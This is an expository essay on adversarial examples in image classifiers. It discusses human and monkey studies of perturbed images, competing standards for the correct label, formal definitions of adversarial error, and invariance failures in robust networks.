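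Robust training makes a network less sensitive to many small changes, but the network must still respond to some changes to tell cats from dogs. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, argue that the remaining sensitivity is to the parts of the picture that distinguish the classes. If changes that make an image look less natural barely affect the score, the gradient has almost no component in those directions, so following it alters the picture in ways that still look natural.

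Srinivas and colleagues also distinguish weak, well-matched and excessive robustness, the last of which suppresses useful sensitivity too. This fits the nine-button experiment, where training at 1 produced perturbations that affected people less, and training at 10 was somewhat less efficient than training at 3. However, Srinivas and colleagues measured how natural a gradient looks by comparing it with the gradients of image-generating models, not by asking people.

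### Neurons in monkeys, and models of human ones

If robust networks respond to some of the same features as the visual system, perturbations computed on them should also change neural activity. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a standard and a robust ResNet-50 in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*. They recorded neurons in two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, and fitted both networks to predict the neurons' firing. Both networks predicted the responses to ordinary photographs about equally well.

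The team then used each network to alter ten photographs in graded steps intended to raise or lower the firing at a chosen site. In the first monkey, firing followed the intended pattern with an average correlation of 0.855 for images from the robust network and 0.470 for those from the standard one. In the second monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308. The robust network's changes seemed to emphasise the outlines of faces, while the standard network's changes seemed to emphasise the texture of hair and fur. The study is small, with five recording sites per monkey, but the difference is large and appeared in both animals.

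In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to control activity at several neural sites at once in macaques. On the first day, they recorded how about ten sites in the same brain area responded to thousands of photographs. Overnight, they fitted a robust network to those responses and computed perturbations meant to push the activity in a chosen direction. On the second day, they showed the monkeys the altered pictures. They ran six such experiments in three monkeys.

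The activity typically moved 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction, roughly two and a half times the unintended change in other directions. A site's normal range covers about four standard deviations. The altered pictures looked nearly the same as the originals, so the study shows that a faint change can strongly affect neurons late in visual processing. A change in firing doesn't establish a change in what an animal sees, and the study didn't test for one, because the monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a dot. The researchers suggest that many patterns of activity may correspond to the same percept.

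Effects on the human brain have so far only been predicted. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) fitted networks to existing brain scans of four people who had looked at 1,000 photographs, then attacked the fitted models. Perturbations of length 5 sharply changed the predictions of models built on standard networks, but seldom carried over from one model to another. Those from robust networks carried over better. Larger perturbations from the robust networks, targeting a brain region that responds to faces, made pictures look more like faces or less like them. Nobody has yet viewed these pictures in a scanner, so the study gives no effect size for human brains.

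### Clearer pictures, and pictures that split the networks

The same technique can make a picture easier to recognise. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2025) used a robust network to make changes of length up to 20 that raised the network's score for the correct category. People then identified animals more accurately among 16 choices. Ordinary enhancement, such as raising the contrast, did not help, although it changed the pictures more.

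Talbot and colleagues also taught beginners to classify moths, skin lesions and tissue samples. They gave one group easier and enhanced pictures first, then gradually harder and less enhanced ones. On unaltered test images, this group's accuracy above chance was 33% to 72% higher than that of people trained on ordinary pictures. Part of the gain came from the choice of easier pictures, but the study is still good evidence that perturbations from robust networks can add features that people use to tell categories apart. In one moth species, for example, the perturbation enlarged the distinctive wing spots.

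However, robust networks do not always agree with people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, 60 people judged 1,008 controversial stimuli, which are images built so that two robust networks confidently give them different labels. The images came from an image generator rather than from small changes to photographs. People chose between the two labels without a time limit. Each of the four networks used to build the images agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. A person's choice matched the majority answer of the other viewers at least 85% of the time.

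Seventeen other robust networks did better on the same images, with an average agreement of 67.3%, but two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. So a robust network is similar enough to human vision that attacks on it produce features people recognise, but it places the boundaries between categories differently. Attacks that use a better model of human vision might therefore have the same effect at a distance shorter than 30.

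### Fooled, or looking at a different picture?

Suppose an attack changes a photograph of a dog by a length of 30, and most viewers now report a crab. One can say they were fooled, because random noise of the same length would have left them seeing the dog. Gaziv and colleagues themselves refer to "bugs" in human vision.

But one could equally say that the attack drew a crab. If a painter had made the same changes by hand, we would probably say the picture now showed a crab, even if the changes took very little paint. The enhanced moths also support this view, because the altered picture really does have larger spots and a viewer who notices them is not mistaken.

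The 2018 images fooled hurried viewers, but people with more time mostly gave the original label, so a longer look could be used to settle the question. Here, longer viewing has made no difference at the durations tested so far. It would help to test people with unlimited time and let them describe the picture in their own words. If they eventually described a dog with odd markings, it would be natural to say that the first glance had misled them. If they still described a crab, it would be hard to say what they had got wrong, because the altered picture is not a record of any real animal.

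The usual scoring method does not account for this doubt. It counts "dog" as right and "crab" as wrong, even though most people who saw the picture answered "crab".

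## Which standard should decide whether an answer is correct?

Calling an answer wrong takes some standard of what the right answer is. The inherited label is one such standard. Researchers have used or proposed several others, often without saying which they meant, because all of them usually agree about ordinary photographs. The main candidates are:

- the inherited label, which somebody gave to the picture before it changed
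- what was in front of the camera
- what people report seeing under stated conditions, such as a fifth of a second and nine buttons
- what an expert would say, or an ideal judge with unlimited time and skill
- whatever answer serves the purpose of the task
- whatever answer the most predictive patterns in the data support

### Four cases where the standards disagree

Adding 2 to the prime number 89 gives 91, which looks prime but is 7 times 13. In a well-known optical illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal when one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has the same arrowheads turned inwards. Someone could also retouch a photograph of a cat until everyone who sees it says "dog", or retouch a photograph of a harmless mole so that it looks like skin cancer.

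| Standard | Is 91 prime? | Cat retouched to look like a dog | Equal lines with arrowheads added | Harmless mole retouched to look cancerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited label | Yes (from 89) | Cat | Equal | Harmless |
| In front of the camera | Does not apply | Cat | Equal | Harmless |
| What people report | Unreliable at a glance | Dog | Unequal | Unreliable without training |
| Expert or ideal judge | No | Dog, from the picture alone | Equal, with a ruler | Cancerous, from the picture alone |
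| Purpose of the task | No | Depends on the task | Equal for a carpenter, unequal for a sign painter | Harmless, for treating the patient |
| Most predictive patterns | No, as for most numbers | Depends on the patterns | Depends on who labelled the data | Depends on the patterns |

In the arithmetic case, the definition of a prime settles the answer, whatever anyone thinks. A label inherited from a nearby number fails because being close to a prime tells us almost nothing about being one. Prediction gives the right answer for a bad reason, which is that most two-digit numbers are not prime. Only 21 of the 90 are, so someone who always answers "not prime" is right 77% of the time but gets 97 wrong.

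The lines are different because looking longer doesn't help. People who know the illusion well still see one line as longer and need a ruler to correct the mistake. A tissue sample would settle the question for the mole, but nobody can take one from a photograph. A dermatologist who sees only the retouched picture should probably say "cancerous", and would still be wrong about the patient.

The cat is the hardest case because "What is this?" could mean "Which animal was photographed?" or "What does the picture show now?" The answer to the first question is a cat, even if someone later alters the file. No outside check, such as a ruler measurement or a tissue sample, can settle the second.

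The inherited label also depends on people more than the table suggests. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Gain* that the labels in image datasets come from what people perceived, not from a verified record of the scene. So the inherited label is usually a human report too, but about the original image.

### Could people ever be wrong?

Many researchers define an adversarial example as an image that a model and a person classify differently. Elsayed and colleagues objected that, under this definition, nobody could make an adversarial example for people, because people's answers would always count as correct. They argued that the definition must be wrong, since people do misjudge what they see. They compared classifying images to identifying prime numbers, where we want a model to give the correct answer rather than the one a hurried person would give.

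Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example" and was one of Elsayed's co-authors, made the same point in his 2018 lecture. He wrote that error is deviation from "some absolute standard of correct behavior". Human labels might be the best available approximation to that standard in object recognition, but they don't define it. He added that people fall for optical illusions, and that ideally we could build a system harder to fool than a person.

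The argument refutes the view that whatever a person answers at any moment is correct, but someone can treat human judgement as the standard without holding that view. They can say that a hurried viewer is wrong because the same viewer would answer differently given more time, which allows for mistakes without any standard outside human judgement.

Elsayed and colleagues relied on this reply when they judged hurried viewers' answers against the answer an unhurried person would give. To check one image of a spider, which hurried viewers often took for a snake, they emailed it to 13 people who could look for as long as they liked.

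The reply works only if some observer is better placed to label the image than the one being judged. In their supplement, Elsayed and colleagues show a cat, not used in the experiment, that already looked rather like a dog and looks more like one after perturbation, even on long inspection. If unhurried people also answer "dog" for such a picture, no better-placed human observer is left to correct them. The nine-button experiment described under "Can a small change alter what people see under ordinary viewing?" comes close to this situation. Elsayed and colleagues concede that anyone who wants to fool people without a time limit will need "a better ground truth signal than visual labeling by humans".

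A judge who sees the original and altered pictures side by side could decide the label, and might say that both show the same cat. But that judge is using information from the original that may be missing from the altered picture. A model receives only the altered picture, so it may have no way to match the judge's answer.

It is also unclear what an absolute standard for altered images would be, whereas primes have a definition and lines can be measured. Elsayed and colleagues admit that it is "philosophically difficult" to say what the real class is when an image isn't a picture of a real object. Their argument shows that correctness can't be the same as somebody's momentary answer, but it doesn't show that all patient viewers could be wrong about what an altered picture depicts.

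### Normal observers in normal conditions

Philosophers have an account of properties that depend on observers but that an individual observer can still be wrong about, and their usual example is colour. John Locke distinguished primary qualities, such as shape and number, from secondary qualities, such as colour. We can check a shape by touch as well as by sight, whereas colour seems to depend on how the mind responds. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) applies this distinction to adversarial images.

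On one common version of the account, a thing is red if it would look red to normal observers in normal conditions. A tomato in a dark cupboard is still red, because it would look red in daylight. A colour-blind person who takes it for brown is mistaken. But normal observers in normal conditions can't all be mistaken about its colour, since their response is what makes the tomato red.

Being a dog is not a property of this kind, because a dog in a convincing cat costume is still a dog even if it fools everyone who sees it, and a vet could prove it. Being a picture of a dog is a better candidate, since we could say that a picture shows a dog if normal observers in normal conditions would see a dog in it.

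On this account, hurried viewers can be fooled, but normal viewers cannot all be fooled at once. Goodfellow might see that as a reason to reject it. But most of us accept the same consequence for colours. It makes little sense to suppose that ripe tomatoes are really blue if they look red to everyone in daylight. The altered cat seems closer to the tomato than to the two lines, because we can say in advance how a ruler could prove everyone wrong about the lines, and nobody has described an equivalent test for the cat.

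It is hard to say what "normal" means. Daylight is both a common condition for seeing colour and a good one for telling things apart, but the common conditions for viewing pictures are not the best ones. People usually glance at a picture on a phone, though they would notice more if they studied it at full size. If "normal" means usual, the brief, unmasked view in the nine-button experiment is a fairly good candidate for the standard. If it means best for noticing detail, there is no obvious limit to how closely people should look, since someone who magnifies a photograph far enough sees coloured squares instead of an animal.

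It's also unclear who the normal observers are. Many birds, and a few people, have an extra type of colour-detecting cell in the eye. Buckner points out that plumage that looks dull to most people can have a striking contrast for such a bird, and that this may explain why a mating display works. The contrast is real, though most of us can't see it. A neural network might likewise be responding to something real that people miss. We can still judge an image classifier by human observers because people will use it, but that standard reflects our choice of audience rather than a fact about the picture.

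Psychologists face a similar choice when they compare people with machines. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* credits Chaz Firestone, co-author of the study of fooling images described earlier, with applying the distinction between performance and competence to such comparisons. The linguist Noam Chomsky made the distinction famous. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* explains competence as roughly what someone can do under favourable conditions, and performance as what they do when extraneous factors interfere. For example, someone whose view of a page is blocked can't read it, but still has the ability to read.

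If competence is the standard, we should discount mistakes that people make only because a mask cut their viewing short. We should make similar allowances for models. A classifier that must choose among 1,000 labels can't answer "a cat with strange noise on it", so a wrong label may partly reflect the limited options. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, also warn that human bias can distort how researchers interpret such comparisons.

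This helps explain why most people trust the longer look over the glance, but it doesn't establish which factors are extraneous. Lack of time is extraneous to reading an X-ray, but not to reading a road sign, which a driver has to recognise before passing it. It also can't explain away every effect on people, since haste probably doesn't account for the nine-button results.

### Training on labels that look wrong

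Human judgment may be the wrong standard. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks are vulnerable to adversarial images because they use patterns that predict the label but that people can't make sense of.

Their definitions cover two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks, shifted so that its average is zero. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

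E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every picture:

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ min over allowed Δ of y · f(x + Δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but a small adversarial change to an image can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not the feature is robust.

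To test whether non-robust features are useful, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For each training picture, say of a cat, they picked another class, say "dog". They added a small perturbation that made a standard network classify the picture as "dog", and changed its label to "dog". They then trained a new network on the altered set and tested it on ordinary pictures with ordinary labels.

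They chose the new labels in two ways. In one version, each picture received a random class, so its visible content was almost no help in predicting its label. In the other, they swapped the classes by a fixed rule, so every cat might be labeled "dog". A network that learned this rule from the visible content would get the ordinary test pictures wrong.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary pictures from a reduced ImageNet |
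|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, labels swapped by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With random labels, the perturbations might have leaked a little visible information about the new class, and Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh's finding that this accounts for a small amount of the accuracy. The fixed labeling rule is the stronger test because whatever a network learned from the original animal would lower its accuracy, so it must have learned about real dogs from perturbations on pictures of cats.

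The result also suggests that perturbations transfer because different networks pick up the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the pictures with swapped labels, and the designs that learned more from these pictures were also fooled more often by transferred perturbations.

The two conditions above don't make "dog" a correct label for the perturbed cat, because both are averages over photographs and their labels. In ordinary photographs the pattern tends to come with a dog, but an attacker adds the pattern without the dog. Similarly, a watermark is good evidence that a banknote is genuine until forgers learn to copy it, but a note with a copied watermark is still forged.

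Predictive success also can't be the whole standard, because a model has to be predicting something. In these experiments, it was predicting the dataset's labels, which came from people. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon, in the sense that people chose which changes ought not to matter, a choice that the training data alone doesn't contain.

Buckner connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call a thing "grue" if it is green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so past observations support both descriptions equally, yet we expect the next emerald to be green. An adversarial image resembles the first emerald after time t. In ordinary photographs, looking like a cat and containing the network's cat pattern nearly always go together, so we can't use those photographs to decide which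 should determine the label when an attacker separates them.

W. V. Quine replied to Goodman that evolution gave us a sense of similarity that has worked well enough to trust. That is a reason to keep identifying cats by their visible features. But, as Buckner says, it doesn't show that features people can't perceive are worthless. In protein folding, features that no human can grasp may be part of why deep learning has been so successful.

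### Signal, noise or lens flare

Buckner argues that the patterns behind adversarial examples may be artefacts, a third category besides noise and signal. Researchers had first assumed that the patterns were noise that networks had memorised, and the relabelling experiment then made it tempting to call them signal. Buckner's example of an artefact is a lens flare. It isn't noise, because we can use it to work out where the light source is and how bright it is, but the lens helped to produce it and there was no glowing disc in the scene. He also describes a forest in Germany where flickering sunlight reliably gave him a migraine aura as he cycled. The aura perfectly predicted that he was in the forest, even though it wasn't a feature of the forest.

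Whether something is an artefact also depends on what we want from the picture. J. J. Abrams filled his first *Star Trek* film with lens flares because he wanted the future to look bright. In that film the flares are part of the intended image, although a viewer who mistook one for a phaser beam would still be wrong. Buckner thinks adversarial images are so confusing because they usually have no purpose except to make people and networks disagree. Their purpose therefore gives us little basis for deciding which of the two is right.

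He suggests two tests for artefacts: whether many different methods find the same feature, and whether changing the feature changes anything else. The migraine aura fails the second test because medicine that removes the aura does not change the forest.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) bears on the first test. It takes non-robust features from networks trained with labels and tests whether they remain useful under other ways of training. According to the summary in *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), it concluded that these features may be shortcuts specific to one way of training, whereas robust features are needed for consistent performance. That makes non-robust features look more like lens flares than like the bird's plumage. It doesn't overturn the relabelling experiment, which used training with labels throughout.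 Buckner notes that initially sceptical groups later replicated that experiment.

Other work shows that the account doesn't cover every adversarial image. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but not others, and a network trained on them learns nothing useful about ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", because the attack exploits a flaw in the network's boundary without adding or removing a feature of the data. Two perturbed pictures of cats may therefore look the same to us even though only one contains a pattern typical of dogs. If predictive patterns were the standard, the answer "dog" would be partly defensible for that picture but not for the other.

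### Three definitions of error

The choice of standard also determines what counts as an error mathematically. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in use, which differ in what they compare the model's answer with. Write f for the model, O for the labelling oracle, x for the original input and x′ for the altered one. The model makes an error on x′ if:

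- f(x′) ≠ f(x), a change of prediction
- f(x′) ≠ O(x), a departure from the inherited label
- f(x′) ≠ O(x′), a departure from the oracle

The three standards agree if the model was right about the original and the alteration hasn't changed the oracle's answer, because f(x), O(x) and O(x′) are then the same label. Otherwise they can disagree, even when the input is a single number.

Suppose each picture has a position between 0 and 1 on a scale from cat to dog. The oracle labels pictures "cat" below 0.50 and "dog" from 0.50 upwards. The model switches slightly too late, at 0.53. The original picture is at 0.48, where both labels are "cat", and the budget ε is 0.06, so an attacker can move it anywhere from 0.42 to 0.54.

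| Picture moved from 0.48 to | Model | Oracle | Change of prediction? | Departs from inherited label? | Departs from oracle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | Cat | Dog | No | No | Yes |
| 0.54 | Dog | Dog | Yes | Yes | No |

At 0.51 the picture has become a dog, but the model still answers "cat", and the usual scoring counts that as correct. When the model switches to "dog" at 0.54, the same scoring counts its answer as an error.

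At this budget the model fails under all three definitions, because under each one the attacker can reach at least one error. With a budget of 0.04, the attacker can get only to 0.52, and the model answers "cat" throughout that range. It therefore counts as perfectly robust by the inherited label, although it is wrong from 0.50 to 0.52. A flawless model, which switches at 0.50 as the oracle does, would fail the same test. Diochnos and colleagues note that, in general, a model identical to the oracle has no errors by the oracle's standard but can have many by the other two.

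The first two definitions can also disagree with each other if the model starts out wrong. At 0.51 the oracle's label is "dog" and the model answers "cat". If the picture moves to 0.54, the model changes its answer to "dog". This changes the prediction but corrects the mistake, since the new answer matches both the inherited label and the oracle's.

The definitions of Wang and colleagues and of Petersen and Zech require the oracle's answer to stay the same, so neither move from 0.48 produces an adversarial example. That is fair at 0.54, where the model is right. But at 0.51 the model is wrong, because the picture changed class and the model's answer did not, and neither definition covers this error.

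The gap between the definitions can be much larger than a few hundredths. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that take a list of random yes-or-no entries and answer "yes" only if certain entries are all "yes". Suppose the true rule depends on 2 entries, and a model has learned a rule that requires those 2 and 18 others. By their formula, changing the answer of a rule with k entries takes k/2 + 2⁻ᵏ flips on average, which is almost exactly 10 for k = 20, so the model looks very stable if we count changes of prediction. It looks fragile if we count mistakes, because an attacker never needs more than 3 flips to reach an input that the model gets wrong. At most 2 flips make the true answer "yes", and the model usually still answers "no" because at least one of the 18 unnecessary entries is "no". If all 18 happen to be "yes", the attacker flips one of them.

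Diochnos and colleagues therefore recommend the oracle's definition, and treat the other two as approximations for when nobody knows O(x′). With images, O(x′) is normally unknown, and *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) sets the oracle's definition aside because it usually can't be measured. Using the inherited label instead is reasonable in practice, but that label is then a stand-in for the oracle's.

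### What the answer is for

For some tasks, however, the inherited label is itself the right standard. Diochnos and colleagues call the definition that uses it "corrupted instance", because it treats x′ as a damaged copy of x and requires the model to recover the truth about the original. If someone tampers with a photograph of a harmless mole, the mole is still harmless, and a diagnostic system should classify it that way regardless of what people see in the altered picture. Even then, a heavy enough alteration can destroy the information needed for a correct answer, so a low score isn't always the model's fault.

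Other tasks call for a label that describes the altered picture, such as searching a photo library for crabs or describing a picture to someone who can't see it. If nearly everyone sees a crab, "crab" is the useful answer, even if the file began as a photograph of a dog. The best available standard for these tasks is what people report seeing under the conditions in which they will look at the picture.

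A change of prediction is a useful measure of a model's stability when we have no labels. Henderson and colleagues propose a finer version for language models, which divides the change in the output by the change in the input and compares the result with what is typical of ordinary data. They say that a large value alone doesn't prove the model made a mistake. If a sentence is on the border between praise and complaint, a small edit can change the correct answer.

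Once we have said what the answer is for and who will look at the picture, some answers are simply wrong. The standard robustness benchmarks specify neither. A network has to name the object in a photograph, but no patient or user needs the answer. Goodfellow called such tests a toy game for basic research. The purpose hardly affects the scoring as long as people still see the original object. But when a photograph of a dog has been altered so that most people see a crab, the benchmark needs a rule for whether the correct label is what people see or the animal that was photographed.

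## What if the label has changed and the model has not noticed?

Robustness tests penalise a model for changing its answer, but not for keeping an answer that no longer fits the picture. Several research groups have found that training a model to keep its answers fixed can make it miss real changes more often.

### Two ways to disagree with the oracle

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues separated the two kinds of mistake in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), and Tramèr and colleagues adapted the distinction to attacks that can change an image only by a limited amount. The model f initially classifies a picture x correctly, so f(x) = O(x) = y, where O is the labelling oracle. An attacker then turns x into x*, which differs from x by at most ε.

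- Sensitivity failure: f(x*) ≠ y, although O(x*) = y.
- Invariance failure: f(x*) = y, although O(x*) is now a different class.

The second definition excludes pictures to which the oracle assigns no label (⊥). To cause an invariance failure, an attacker therefore has to change the picture enough that the oracle gives it a different label; making it unrecognizable is not enough. The model disagrees with the oracle in both sensitivity and invariance failures, but scoring by the label inherited from the original picture catches only sensitivity failures.

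A model that answers "3" to every picture shows why sensitivity and invariance failures both matter. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that no perturbation can change its answer, so it has no sensitivity failures. But when someone redraws a 3 as another digit, the model still answers "3", which is an invariance failure.

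Real networks can also give the same answer after an image has changed enormously. In a 2018 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier that can run backwards because it turns each picture into an equally long list of numbers without losing information. A thousand of these numbers are the scores for the ImageNet classes, and only these determine the classifier's answer. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. This network was about as accurate as some common ones, and a gradient attack on an ordinary ResNet-152 had nearly the same effect.

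Jacobsen and colleagues point out that, without a limit on the change, one of these pictures can be either an invariance failure or an ordinary sensitivity failure, depending on which photograph we start from. Suppose the scores came from a cat photograph and everything else from a dog photograph. If we start from the cat, the result is an invariance failure, because the picture now shows a dog and the model's output is still "cat". If we start from the dog, it is a sensitivity failure, because the picture still shows a dog and the output has changed to "cat".

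A budget separates the two by requiring the altered picture to be close to the original. It also prevents an attacker who wants an invariance failure for an 8 from submitting an unaltered 3 that the model happens to misread as an 8.

### What a budget can and cannot rule out

Whether an invariance failure is possible within the budget depends on ε*(x), introduced earlier as the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label:

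ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither y nor ⊥ }

If the budget is at least ε*(x), it allows a picture whose true label differs from that of x. To pass the robustness test at x, a model must give that picture the label of x, which is wrong, so no model can both pass the test and label the picture correctly.

A budget below ε*(x) doesn't force any error, but it can leave some errors untested. Goodfellow's digits, described earlier, included a 4 and a 9 at a Euclidean distance of 2.83, and a 4 that stayed readable under noise of length 4.8. If we test the 4 from that pair with a budget of 2.5, the test excludes the 9, but it also excludes a readable 4 with noise of length 4.8. A model can then pass the test while misreading the noisy 4. If we raise the budget to 5 to include the noisy 4, we also include the 9, and the test requires the model to call the 9 a 4.

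Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance measure that would remedy this is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Such a measure, which they call aligned with the oracle, would place every picture closer to all pictures with its own label than to any picture with a different label.

If we had an aligned distance, we could take one labelled example of each digit and give any new digit the label of its nearest example. Alignment means that a new 7 is closer to the example 7 than to the other nine examples, so this rule would never make a mistake. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives us an aligned distance, which is 0 between two pictures if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise.

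The proof rules out an easy way to find the perfect distance, but a robustness test needs only a distance and a budget that together exclude changes of label near the test pictures, even if a cat in another pose counts as far away. The proof doesn't show that this is impossible, but it does mean we can't assume a convenient distance has this property. We have to check by asking whoever serves as the oracle.

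### Turning an 8 into a 3

Tramèr and colleagues checked it for handwritten digits, the only pictures on which networks had reached high robustness at large budgets. The pictures are 28 by 28 pixels and nearly pure black and white. The attack doesn't use a network's gradient, because it searches for a short route across the oracle's boundary instead of the model's. To change an 8 by altering only a few pixels, it works as follows:

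1. Collect the training pictures that have any label except 8.
2. Rotate, shift, slant and resize them slightly, which should leave their labels alone, and pick the version that matches the 8 most closely. Here it is a 3.
3. Mark the pixels where the 8 and the aligned 3 differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
4. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8. Three clusters give eight candidates.
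5. Use an image-generating model to score how much each candidate looks like a real digit, and keep a convincing one.

The last three steps matter because much of the difference between two digits does not affect their labels. In this example, only one of the clusters turned the 8 into a 3. Removing the others halved the number of changed pixels on average, and the successful attacks changed about 26 of the 784 pixels.

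A second version limits the largest change to any pixel instead. It aligns a digit of another class in the same way, then moves each pixel of the original towards the matching pixel of that digit by up to ε, which was 0.3 or 0.4 of the full range. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, with an editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the picture agreed on a label other than the original.

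| Attack | Pictures with a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Few pixels changed | 55% |
| Largest change 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| Largest change 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Largest change 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| Largest change 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two. The 55% is less certain, because the paper's counts for the 100 few-pixel pictures add up to 107: 55 with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without a consensus. In the 2019 version of the study, the first number is 48, which brings the total to 100. The higher figure may include pictures where the new label was merely the most common answer. With either figure, about half of the pictures had become a different digit.

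The gap between 37% and 88% matters more, because it shows that a person with an image editor found label changes that the algorithm missed. A weak automatic attack can therefore make a perturbation budget look much safer than it is.

### A proof that the answer will not change

One of the tested networks came with a certificate, a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget can change its answer. For 87% of the test digits, the network provably gives the correct original label under every change of up to 0.4 per pixel. This is a much stronger result than ordinary robust accuracy, which we measure only against the attacks we tried.

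Yet the network's label matched people's on only 12% of the handmade pictures, close to the rate for guessing among ten digits. People saw a new digit in 88% of them, and the network kept giving the old label, as certified. The proof is still correct, because it covers only f, and the change was in O. If a person can turn a certified 3 into a 5 within the budget, the certificate also proves that the network will get the 5 wrong.

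On the 100 automatic pictures, the network gave the original label 96% of the time. In the paper's introduction, the figure for how often the network agreed with people is 60%, but in the results it is 63%. The label had changed on 37% of the pictures, so 63% is what we would expect if the network agreed with people on exactly the pictures whose label hadn't changed.

There is some case for keeping the original label, because rounding every pixel to black or white restores the original digit almost perfectly. This works because a black pixel can rise only to 0.4 and a white one can fall only to 0.6. In the 2019 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues describe a classifier that does this rounding first. It is very robust, but it doesn't respond to a change that turns a 1 into a 4 for people. That suits finding out what someone wrote on a form before it was tampered with, but not reading what the form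 shows now. The rounding also depends on the pictures being black and white, so it wouldn't work for photographs.

The certified network isn't the only example. Tramèr and colleagues compared an undefended network with five robust ones on the automatically generated pictures that people had relabelled.

| Relabelled pictures | Undefended network agrees with people | Five robust networks agree with people |
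|---|---|---|
| Few pixels changed | 80% | 27–58% |
| Largest change 0.3 | 33% | 0–19% |
| Largest change 0.4 | 51% | 8–27% |

The middle row is based on only about 21 pictures, and the comparison depends on which undefended network is used. The undefended network in the 2019 version agreed with people on 54% of the few-pixel pictures, a lower rate than two of the robust networks, and on none of the pictures with a largest change of 0.3.

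A better-controlled experiment trained the same design of network with different budgets. Again, networks trained with larger budgets agreed less with people. The effect extended beyond the budget used in training. A network trained at 0.2 had a robust accuracy of only 6% against ordinary attacks at 0.3, but it was already worse than an undefended network at detecting that a digit had changed by that much.

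### Why overly robust networks pass ordinary tests

Oddly, a network can ignore changes this large and still read new digits correctly. This is partly because the dataset leaves out awkward cases. Its digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, and images of different digits usually differ greatly, so the network never trains on a 3 and a 5 similar enough to expose the problem.

But the certified network also did well on digits it hadn't seen, so it must be using some feature that predicts the label and survives large perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues call this an overly robust feature. One example they give is the number of pixels brighter than the midpoint of the range, which in this dataset is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8 and is barely affected by changes of 0.4. Outside the dataset the clue is almost useless, since anyone can write an 8 with a thin pen.

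They also give a small mathematical model. Each input has a hidden class z, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the following features:

- x₁ = z/2. The oracle's label is the sign of x₁.
- x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise.
- d further features, each with a faint average tendency of z/√d and a lot of noise.

k measures how unreliable the extra features are. In the wider world k might be 100, so x₂ matches the class only 50.5% of the time and is nearly useless. Collecting and tidying a dataset removes unusual cases, which lowers k. At k = 1.1, x₂ matches the class about 95% of the time.

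If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.99, a classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ never changes its answer, because x₂ is always 1 or −1 before the attack. Its robust accuracy is about 95%, ignoring the small rate of labelling mistakes in the data model. But x₁ is only half a unit from zero, so the attacker can reverse the true label of every input. The classifier then disagrees with the oracle on every input it originally got right.

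The same model also produces the opposite failure. The most accurate classifier on the tidied data gives some weight to all the faint features. With 10,000 of them, changes on the order of 0.01 to each are together enough to reverse its prediction. This matches Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of sensitivity failures, that networks rely on patterns that are predictive but fragile, unlike the x₂ pattern, which is predictive but too sturdy.

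In their 2018 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using every feature that bears on it. They propose training a second classifier to predict the label from the numbers the main network ignores, while the main network learns to keep information about the label out of those numbers.

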